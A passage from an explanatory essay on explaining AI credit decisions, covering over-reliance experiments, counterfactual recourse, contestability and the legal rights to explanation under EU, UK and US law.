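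Marusich and colleagues expected accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but they found no significant drop, though the study doesn't rule one out. The comparison of right and wrong predictions was exploratory. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers also generated explanations with newer ones, and the texts were similar enough that they didn't expect very different results. Plain, neutral prose was enough to make people follow wrong advice more often, which is worrying for a lender because avoiding pushy language won't solve the problem.

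### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make wrong advice easy to spot. In five experiments with 731 participants, Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's suggested path highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

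The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no difference in small and medium ones. Explanations that were easier to check also worked better. A highlighted path is much easier to follow than a list of directions such as "left, up, right". Paying people more for correct answers reduced over-reliance too.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. A simple version of this idea is that checking is worthwhile if

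$$c < (1-q)\,L$$

where *c* is the cost of checking, *q* is the probability that the AI is right, and *L* is the loss from a wrong answer. (This assumes that a check always finds and corrects an error.) A small maze is cheap to check with or without the highlighted path. A large one is cheap to check only with it. The inequality also suggests that people have less reason to check an AI as it becomes more accurate, so they may accept more of the errors that remain.

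A maze is an unusually favourable case, because a path that avoids the walls proves that the exit is right. A feature attribution doesn't prove that a loan decision is right. If it shows that high credit utilisation counted against an applicant, a loan officer can check the utilisation figure against a bank statement, but can't tell from the attribution whether the applicant would default. Explanations may therefore help officers catch errors in the file more than errors in the model's predictions.

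Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that an explanation can help people even if it doesn't let them verify the advice. A general warning that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants wouldn't verify any single recommendation, but it could help the officer decide when to depend on their own knowledge. This seems right, and such a warning also takes less work to produce than an explanation of every case.

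#### Making people think first

Another remedy is to stop people from accepting advice immediately. Buçinca and colleagues analysed data from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to either make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

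When the AI was wrong, these obstacles reduced the share of people who accepted its ingredient from 64% to 48% and raised the share who picked the right one from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so the obstacles undid only part of the harm. Over all questions, people gave the best complete answer 33% of the time with the obstacles and 35% without them, not a significant difference. The obstacles therefore changed which mistakes people made but had little effect on how many. This could still be worthwhile for a lender if wrongly accepting the model's advice does more damage than wrongly rejecting it.

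Raees and Papangelis also list forced reflection and second opinions among the methods that have improved appropriate reliance, while ordinary feature-based and example-based explanations had no clear effect. But 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed tested laypeople, so the review is weak evidence about experienced loan officers.

#### Letting people learn from outcomes

People may also need to find out when the advice was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers collected by Vaccaro and colleagues. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each decision. When people had both explanations and this feedback, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30. When people had explanations without feedback, the two together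 did worse than the better one alone by 0.31. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This could explain why explanations appear to do nothing on average, since 148 of the 172 effect sizes with explanations came from conditions without feedback. But the interval for the positive result runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero, and no study randomly assigned people to have feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, although the result kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues examined. The persuasion experiment also counts somewhat against the idea, because its participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, and the explanations still didn't improve their accuracy. But twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from.

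Feedback is harder to arrange in lending than in an experiment. The lender may wait years to find out whether an approved applicant repays, and it never finds out whether a refused one would have. Officers could get quick feedback by practising on old loans with known outcomes, but that feedback would cover only the kinds of people the lender approved in the past.

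## Usefulness to the person affected

A loan officer sees the explanation before deciding and has the whole file to compare it with. A refused applicant sees it afterwards, with no access to the model and often no copy of the data it used. What would help depends on what the applicant wants to do:

| Aim | What helps |
|---|---|
| Understand the decision | The main reasons, and why the lender cares about them |
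| Find an error | The values the lender recorded |
| Contest the decision | Grounds for asking the lender to look again |
| Get a different result next time | A counterfactual the applicant can act on |

A list of principal reasons partly serves the first aim, but an applicant may understand that recent credit inquiries counted against them without knowing why a lender would care. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that affected people also need a justification, meaning the norms and values that guide the system's use. This helps them judge whether the outcome is acceptable and choose how to contest it.

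*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) separates the last two aims. People contest a past decision to change it, and seek *recourse* to get a different decision in the future. Recourse starts from the assumption that the past decision was right, so it can be bad advice for someone the lender wrongly refused. An applicant with a misreported balance could spend a year paying off debts to get a loan they already qualified for.

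The two aims can also call for different counterfactuals. If a rejected job applicant would have got an interview had he been white, he has a strong reason to contest the decision, but he can't use the information as advice because advice has to name something he can change, such as his experience. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can serve both purposes. This seems right for discrimination but too strong in general. For example, a loan applicant who learns that lower credit utilisation would have led to approval knows to reduce it if the recorded figure is right and to dispute the figure if it is wrong.

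### When an entry in the file is wrong

Suppose one of the four entries in the applicant's file is a mistake, and the lender corrects it:

| Wrong entry | Named in the notice? | Score after correction | Decision (cut-off 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | No | 5.5 | Approved |
| Utilisation | No | 5.5 | Approved |
| Delinquency | Yes | 6.5 | Refused |
| Inquiries | Yes | 7 | Refused |

The notice names exactly the two entries whose correction would not change the decision, and omits the two whose correction would. If utilisation is the mistake, the notice sends the applicant to check two entries that are correct. Having found nothing wrong, the applicant may reasonably conclude that the file is accurate. (The cut-off matters here. At 7.5, correcting any one entry would lead to approval, though correcting credit history or utilisation would still lower the score most.)

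A counterfactual would do better only if it included utilisation, where the mistake is. One of the three counterfactuals given earlier for this applicant does, so a lender that picked one at random would point to the mistake a third of the time.

The wording of an explanation can also affect whether the person notices an error. Huang and Grote describe a woman called Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too high a ratio of debt to income. The bank's figure is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error, out-of-date records or a wrong formula. If the bank states the ratio below which it would have approved her, she can see that hers is already lower and realise there is a mistake. A letter that mentioned only "excessive debt" would not give her that clue.

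Huang and Grote propose skipping the explanation and asking applicants to confirm their records. This is much more reliable than hoping the applicant is given the right counterfactual. The bank would need to show calculated values, such as the ratio, as well as the raw entries, or a wrong formula would go unnoticed.

Explanations could still help with a long file, because few people will check hundreds of entries carefully. The lender could start its list with the entries whose correction would lower the score most. Single-factor effects identify these entries better than Shapley values do, except where a penalty applies if either of two entries is bad.

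### How recourse works and why it fails

To find a counterfactual, software searches for an altered version of the application that the model would approve and that stays as close as possible to the original:

$$x' = \arg\min_{z}\; d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(z) < 6$$

Here *x* is the application, *z* is any altered version, *s* is the risk score and *d* measures the distance between two applications. To produce usable advice, the software also must not alter anything the applicant can't change, such as age. Most methods search by trial and improvement, so the alternative they find is close but may not be the closest.

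The change that software recommends depends largely on how it measures distance. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either £3,000 more income or two more years of credit history. A common approach divides each change by how much that feature varies among past applicants. If the standard deviations are £15,000 and eight years, the changes come to 0.2 and 0.25, so the software recommends the smaller one, the higher income. But the applicant may have no way of earning more, while they could gain the two years of credit history just by waiting.

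Barocas and colleagues call this a hidden assumption: that the training data alone can show how changes in different features compare. They identify several others:

- The recommended change corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" is a result, and the applicant still has to find a way to achieve it.
- The features matter only to this decision. A better-paid job might mean moving away from a parent who needs care.
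- The decision has only two outcomes. If the lender also sets interest rates, the smallest change that leads to approval may lead to a very expensive loan.
- The model is monotonic, meaning that going further in the recommended direction never hurts. A model might treat very high incomes as a sign of irregular self-employment, so an applicant who earned far more than the advice required could fail again.
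- The model stays the same.

The last assumption is especially doubtful because recourse takes time. Suppose the applicant lowers their utilisation and reapplies a year later with a score of 5.5. If the lender has tightened its cut-off from 6 to 5, it will refuse them again. Advice with a safety margin would still work, because an applicant who also waited for the old inquiries to drop off the file would score 3. But a bigger margin requires the applicant to do more, and it may not help if the lender has switched to a model that relies on different factors.

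Advice can also become less useful when many people follow it. If many applicants lower their recorded utilisation by moving debts to accounts the lender can't see, low utilisation becomes a less reliable sign of a safe borrower. The lender's next model will probably give it less weight, including for applicants who did pay off their debts.

Huang and Grote also discuss the problem that changing one feature often changes others. Opening another credit card can lower utilisation by raising the total credit available, but the application adds an inquiry. Some researchers therefore search for the easiest *action* and use a causal model to predict everything it would change. This formulates the problem better, but a lender that knows only how features correlate among past borrowers can't build such a model reliably.

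Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here. Counterfactuals are supposed to respect people's autonomy, but to choose a helpful one, the lender would have to know a lot about the applicant's life and decide what would be good for them. Huang and Grote suggest letting applicants test changes of their own choosing. This also makes it harder for the lender to give only the explanations that suit it.

Huang and Grote would limit the number of tests, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. In the loan example, four tests that each change one factor would find both single changes that lead to approval. With 20 factors there are more than a million combinations, so applicants need some idea of where to start. Huang and Grote therefore also propose case workers who know the model and the relevant law.

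Some evidence suggests that such helpers would use these tools. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* studied social counsellors who help people contest administrative decisions. The counsellors wanted information about procedures, interactive tools for exploring a model's predictions, and short, simple explanations written with clients' feelings in mind. The study also found that human help remained crucial.

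### What explanations do to people's willingness to appeal

ResponseSource's November 2026 press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reported an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. (A 2025 workshop paper called *Explanation matters*, listed on Professor Brian Barry's Trinity College Dublin profile, is probably an earlier version of the study.)

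On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. These are large effects for a short text, although the averages suggest that people with explanations still leaned towards appealing. None of the participants had lost a real case, and intentions reported on a questionnaire may poorly predict what people do when an appeal costs money.

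The researchers think explanations increase trust mainly by making people feel that the court respects them. Feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. But the experiment varied only the explanations, so this estimate depends on a statistical model of how respect and trust are related.

Other studies find that reasons and a chance to be heard affect how fair a decision seems. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap narrowed when people got a hearing before the AI judge, and when its decisions were easier to interpret. The style of explanation may matter less. Binns and colleagues found that style affected people's sense of justice mainly when they could compare several styles.

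How people see a decision can depend more on whether they like the result than on who made it. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 participants that either a lecturer or an AI had allocated their university course topics, using an identical process. Participants' perceptions depended on whether they got a favourable topic, not on who had supposedly chosen it. If a lender surveys its customers about fairness, their answers may therefore mostly reflect whether they were approved.

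None of these measures shows whether an explanation helped anyone who had been treated wrongly. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them by mistake, and tries three kinds of letter. (These figures are invented.)

| Letter | Wrongly refused people who contest (of 50) | Rightly refused people who contest (of 950) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Reassuring | 15 | 285 | 300 |
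| Informative | 35 | 190 | 225 |

The reassuring letter makes everyone a quarter less likely to contest the decision. The informative letter gives the recorded values and what would have changed the decision, so people whose records contain an error are more likely to notice it, and the others are more likely to accept the result. The informative letter leads to the fewest complaints and the most errors found.

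Fewer appeals are a good result if the people who drop out had no case, but not if people with good cases drop out because the letter sounded respectful. Compared with no explanation, the reassuring letter saves the lender 100 reviews and leaves five more mistakes uncorrected, assuming that a review always finds the mistake. That is worthwhile only if correcting a wrongful refusal matters less than avoiding 20 reviews, and the lender benefits while the applicants are harmed. The Dublin results don't separate right rulings from wrong ones, so they can't show which kind of letter the explanations resembled. The researchers could find out by giving some participants a ruling with a detectable error.

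### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanation methods don't give people enough to contest a decision. They imagine a rejected loan applicant who learns from LIME that asking for a *larger* loan would have raised their chance of approval. They ask whether this apparent fault in the model would give the lender a good reason to reverse the refusal.

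They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. It is *normatively* wrong if the applicant would have repaid, which nobody can observe at the time. It is *epistemically* wrong if the applicant's true probability of repayment, given the features the lender considers, meets the lender's own standard. This can happen because the model estimates the probability badly or the file contains an error.

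They then assume that the applicant's intuitions about lending are correct and work out what follows when an explanation conflicts with them. One such intuition is that very similar applicants should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a very similar applicant whom the lender would approve. If the intuition is correct, the model must be wrong about one of the two, but its mistake could be approving the hypothetical applicant rather than rejecting the real one.

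LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. If larger loans are riskier but LIME shows the model treating them as safer, and LIME describes the model closely enough, then the model's estimated probability is wrong for someone similar to the applicant. The error may be too small to change anyone's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision for similar cases. Most models make some errors, so showing that one exists for a similar applicant is a poor reason to overturn a particular refusal.

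Freiesleben and colleagues think three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is a wrong entry in the file whose correction would change the decision. If the lender objected that its model might be wrong about the corrected file, it would be questioning the model it uses for everyone. Another is relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as early drafts of an essay from a student accused of cheating. A lender usually has no model that can weigh such evidence, so the applicant has to negotiate.

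The third is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about this applicant, so a model trained this way has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about them.

This evidence doesn't meet the standard that Freiesleben and colleagues set for explanations. If refusal is correct, the lender's model is not one of the 30 wrong ones, and the refusal should stand. Disagreement among the models shows that the case was close or that the data contain little information about people like the applicant. That is a good reason for a person to review the decision, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

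Huang and Grote give the best reply to this argument, and they begin from the same point. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and they require explanations to provide only the first. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point for contesting a decision, though they consider it a very weak signal.

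An explanation becomes a much stronger signal when applicants combine it with facts about themselves. The proofs cover explanations combined with general intuitions, such as that larger loans are riskier, but the loan applicant also has a bank statement. They learn from the counterfactual about utilisation which entry to check, and they see from the statement that the entry is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that such an error can justify reversing the decision. They also recommend letting people run the model on corrected values, which is a way of producing counterfactuals.

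An explanation can also help someone notice that a model lacks a relevant fact. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual explanation is that the model would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a shortage of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him see that the model hasn't accounted for his thalassaemia, although he needs to know a fair amount of medicine to make the connection.

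Discrimination is a separate ground for contesting a decision, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. If changing only an applicant's race would have changed the result, the applicant has reason to object even if the model estimated the risk accurately. Applicants would also need to test combinations of attributes. Huang and Grote point out that a model might favour white men even though changing only race or only sex makes no difference.

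The argument still holds against a lender that sends a counterfactual and claims that it gives the applicant everything needed to contest the decision. If every entry is correct and the applicant has no new evidence, knowing that lower credit utilisation would have led to approval gives them no reason to think the lender misjudged the risk.

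## What the law lets an affected person ask for

When a refused applicant asks the lender why, how much the lender must explain depends on where the applicant lives, how much of the decision was automated, and the type of loan. Two people refused by the same model for the same reasons may therefore be entitled to quite different answers.

The table lists five rights that could apply. The GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the UK has its own version of it. Regulation B implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

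| Right | Who has it, and when | What they get | Time limit | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Anyone who asks about a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and likely consequences | One month, or up to three for complex requests | Trade secrets and other people's data may narrow the answer |
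| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumers who ask about a credit assessment that involved automated processing of their data | An explanation of the assessment, a chance to comment, and a review by a person | Left to national law | Excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone who asks about a significant, harmful decision based on a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Gives way to other EU rights; exempts most existing systems |
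| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Anyone subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and ways to comment, reach a person and contest it | None stated | Does not apply if a person was meaningfully involved |
| US Regulation B | Applicants refused credit, whether by a person or a model | The specific principal reasons | 30 days from a completed application | The lender may wait for the applicant to ask for the reasons |

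### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

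Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, so it can be unclear who made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in 2023 in *SCHUFA*, a case about a German agency. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The applicant can then ask for an explanation from the agency, which knows how it calculated the score. But if a loan officer seriously weighs the score against other evidence, the decision is not solely automated and the applicant may not be able to rely on Article 15(1)(h).

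The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

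An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough. The company disclosed nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already complied. CK went to court again, and the court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value.

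The CJEU did not adopt this list. It held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. They must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining.

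The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A clear and plausible letter does not comply if it misdescribes how the model reached its score. The CJEU added that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the assessment it had described to CK and the one behind the refusal.

The CJEU also said that the Austrian court could find it enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and her co-authors had proposed in 2017 partly with the GDPR in mind. But the CJEU left the decision to the national court. It also did not say which changes a company should report when several would have changed the result, so our lender could still choose one that does not involve utilisation.

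A separate part of Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The CJEU pointed to this right, rather than the right to an explanation, as the way to check whether the data are correct. The applicant could therefore ask for the recorded utilisation figure even if the lender left it out of the explanation. An applicant who suspects a mistake should ask for both the copy and the explanation.

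### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally denied people access to their data where giving access would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

A company that thinks an answer would expose trade secrets or other people's data must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that particular case and decides how much the person may see. It may limit the disclosure, but the person should still get some information.

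The same procedure matters for checking whether an explanation is true. The Austrian expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule over twelve months, so that she could test the company's explanation. The CJEU did not give her an automatic right to such a list, which would have contained data about other people. She therefore has to take much of the explanation on trust unless an authority or court examines it.

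An authority can demand all the information it needs from the company. This partly answers Bordt and colleagues' objection that outsiders cannot show that a lender picked a convenient explanation. With access to the model, the authority can check whether a stated counterfactual is true, though it may be unable to prove that one attribution method was the right choice.

Companies that breach these rights risk fines of up to €20 million or 4% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also claim compensation for harm.

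### Consumer credit

Since 20 November 2026, EU consumers have had a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which each country implements in its own law. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) points out that this right is much easier to trigger than the GDPR right. The credit assessment only has to *involve* automated processing of personal data, so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an officer approve the result.

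The consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. They can also give their own view and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. The review could matter more to our applicant than the explanation, because they could send the bank statement to the reviewer.

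Górski finds the content of the explanation "anything but clear". "Logic" could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a full set of equations. He treats the GDPR as an important guide to the meaning because its wording is similar. If courts agree, the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would probably apply here too, and neither a bare mention of AI nor a page of equations would be enough.

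### Does Article 86 of the AI Act already apply?

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if the decision was not solely automated, as long as the deployer based it on the system's output.

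The European Union changed the Act's timetable in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Whether Article 86 already applies depends on how several provisions fit together:

1. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026.
2. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027.
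3. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that obligations the Omnibus does not address keep their original dates. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026.
4. But the amended Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before "the date of application of Chapter III". The Act applies to their operators, a term that includes deployers, only if the systems undergo significant design changes from that date.

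If the date in the fourth step is 2 December 2027, every Annex III system in use today is exempt for now, so hardly anyone can rely on the right to an explanation yet.

This seems the best reading, though the wording could be read differently. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the sections of Chapter III different starting dates, the earliest in August 2025. An applicant could argue that one of the earlier dates counts, which would bring systems that lenders have introduced or redesigned since then under the rules. But according to the Omnibus's explanatory recitals, the exemption is for systems already on the market before the relevant provisions apply, which for the rules on Annex III systems is December 2027.

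After December 2027, a lender could still use an older model outside the Act until it significantly changes the design. Whether routine retraining counts as such a change will therefore matter a great deal. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

Article 86 also applies only to the extent that no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers credit scoring. This looks right for an ordinary consumer loan but too broad as a general rule. The directive does not cover mortgages or a sole trader's business loan, while Annex III covers the creditworthiness of individuals in general. If an officer made the final decision on one of these loans, the GDPR right might not apply either, in which case Article 86 could.

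### The United Kingdom

In February 2026 the UK replaced Article 22 of its GDPR with four new articles. The EU version forbids solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows them if the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C, with tighter rules for sensitive data such as health records.

Those safeguards must give people information about the decision, whether or not they ask for it, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But Article 22C does not mention an explanation or specify how detailed the information must be. An applicant who wants to know how the model worked can still make an access request under UK law. UK courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account when interpreting the right of access, but they do not have to follow it.

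What an affected person can ask for depends largely on whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. An officer who accepts every score without looking at the file would be hard to count as meaningfully involved. The experiments on over-reliance described earlier suggest a harder case, in which an officer reads the file but still follows the model's wrong advice.

### The United States

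Regulation B imposes the oldest of these duties and is the least concerned with technology. A lender that refuses an application must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The lender must either state its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender must reply within 30 days. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

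The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, withdrew guidance on these notices in 2025, but it kept the underlying duty when it amended the regulation in 2026. A lender that uses a complex model still has to work out the principal reasons for its decision.

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly makes up for what such a notice leaves out. If the refusal relied on a report from a credit bureau, the lender must name the bureau and tell the applicant that they can request a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute any errors. Our applicant's report should show the balances and limits behind the utilisation figure, although the notice doesn't refer the applicant to them.

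State law may add rights. California's privacy regulations let people ask about the logic of automated technology used for significant decisions and how it produced their result. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. But the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders handle under federal financial rules, so a refused borrower may gain little. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required reasons, a chance to correct data and an appeal. Legislators postponed it the following year, and its original text is not a reliable guide to organisations' current duties.

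### Can technical explanations satisfy these duties?

A lender that owes someone an explanation will often start with the output of a method such as SHAP, which fits some legal duties better than others. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and a ranked attribution can supply a list of them, as in the Wells Fargo procedure. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure, which no attribution contains. That role depends on facts about the lender, such as whether an officer could overrule the score and whether anyone considered doing so.

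Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to measure how well ten explanation methods meet the Act's requirements. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, and a legal expert on the team judged which properties each article requires. For Article 86, they wanted explanations that name all the features that influenced the output and no others, stay stable under small changes, and are short. They gave half weight to resisting deliberate manipulation.

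Each method's score is the average of its results for faithfulness, robustness and simplicity, on a scale up to 1. Their ratings give these results for five of the methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
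| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP's lead depends heavily on its perfect mark for faithfulness. The loan example gives reason to doubt that mark, since changing the reference case reduced the Shapley value for utilisation from 2 to 0 without changing the model. If SHAP had received 3 out of 5 on both parts of faithfulness, its overall score would have been 0.67, level with RuleSHAP and DiCE and slightly below Anchors.

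The ratings are a matter of judgement. The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the first set, then revised all of them in light of the literature. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they did not run the same test on the ratings. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove compliance. The scores are best used to rule out weak candidates, such as a method that gives a different answer each time it runs.

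In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues examined several areas of European law and found that each requires explanations to have different properties, which existing methods do not fully provide. They were particularly concerned about whether explanations are correct and whether methods indicate how confident a reader should be in them.

#### Explanation or justification

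Górski thinks that better methods would not solve the legal problem. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the *context of discovery*, which is how someone arrives at a conclusion, and the *context of justification*, which is how they defend it. A judge has to give reasons that support the ruling, but nobody expects a description of the neurons that fired while the judge considered the case. Górski argues that technical explanations describe discovery, while a refused borrower needs a justification.

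He argues that explanation methods arose to meet developers' needs, while consumers need knowledge they can use to protect their interests. Raw attributions, or a bare statement that the lender used AI, do not give them that knowledge. He concludes that a lender should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, and show how they lead to the decision.

He compares the lender to a court that consults an expert. A Polish court may depart from the expert's opinion, and it cannot justify its judgment just by saying that the expert decided the matter. Likewise, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal by pointing to a credit agency's score.

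National courts have often required less. Górski cites an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian federal court that required companies to disclose only how much weight each factor carried in general. He objects that such figures can mislead. For example, income might account for half the weight across all applicants, while credit history decided this applicant's case. The objection is good, but it is as much a case for a better explanation of the individual decision as for a justification.

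His evidence that people cannot use technical explanations is also narrower than his conclusion. It includes studies of two groups of lawyers, who were not trying to find out why a bank had refused them a loan. One group struggled with highlighted text, and the other found technical explanations of tax cases unlike anything they normally worked with.

The CJEU's remark about counterfactuals is the strongest support for the contrary view. A statement that the lender would have approved the loan with lower utilisation comes from running the model on an altered file and contains no legal reasoning, yet the CJEU thought a court could find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. Górski's criticism is stronger against tables of weights than against counterfactuals, which an applicant can act on. He himself notes that an explanation revealing reliance on age could help someone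 challenge the decision as discriminatory.

A justification alone would also be dangerous. Our lender could defend the refusal by citing the delinquency and the inquiries, which any credit officer would accept as reasons for caution. This defence would sound just as convincing if a mistaken utilisation figure had tipped the decision. The CJEU's requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" rules out such an answer, as does the US rule that reasons must relate to the factors the lender scored. Górski proposes a justification in addition to a technical explanation, which avoids the problem as long as the lender derives the justification from the explanation.

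In that order, a justification can also state the norms behind the decision, which Kolarova and Schmude think affected people need. Writing one also lets the lender check its decision. If a faithful explanation shows that the model refused someone because of a factor nobody at the lender can defend, the lender should reconsider the decision before sending the letter.

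## How an organisation should answer a request

The law entitles the refused applicant to an answer but leaves the lender to work out how to produce one. The most detailed instructions are in *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), which advises businesses on what to put in a reply. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center wrote it for Austria's social affairs ministry, along with a manual of the same name for consumers. Both include model letters. In the UK, the ICO, which regulates data protection, and The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, published joint guidance (2020) on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, gives its view in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

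None of this is binding. The Austrian manuals predate the 2026 changes to the AI Act, so their dates for Article 86 are unreliable. The joint UK guidance describes good practice and is under review, according to ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 3*. The ICO has been consulting since March 2026 on new draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). In November, its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on the subject as forthcoming.

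### Before anyone asks

A lender can explain only a decision that it can reconstruct, so it must do much of the work before launch. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* divides that work among a product manager, the team that develops the system, the staff who use its results, the compliance team (including the data protection officer) and senior management. In a small firm, one person may do several of these jobs.

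| Step | Who is responsible | Likely failure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
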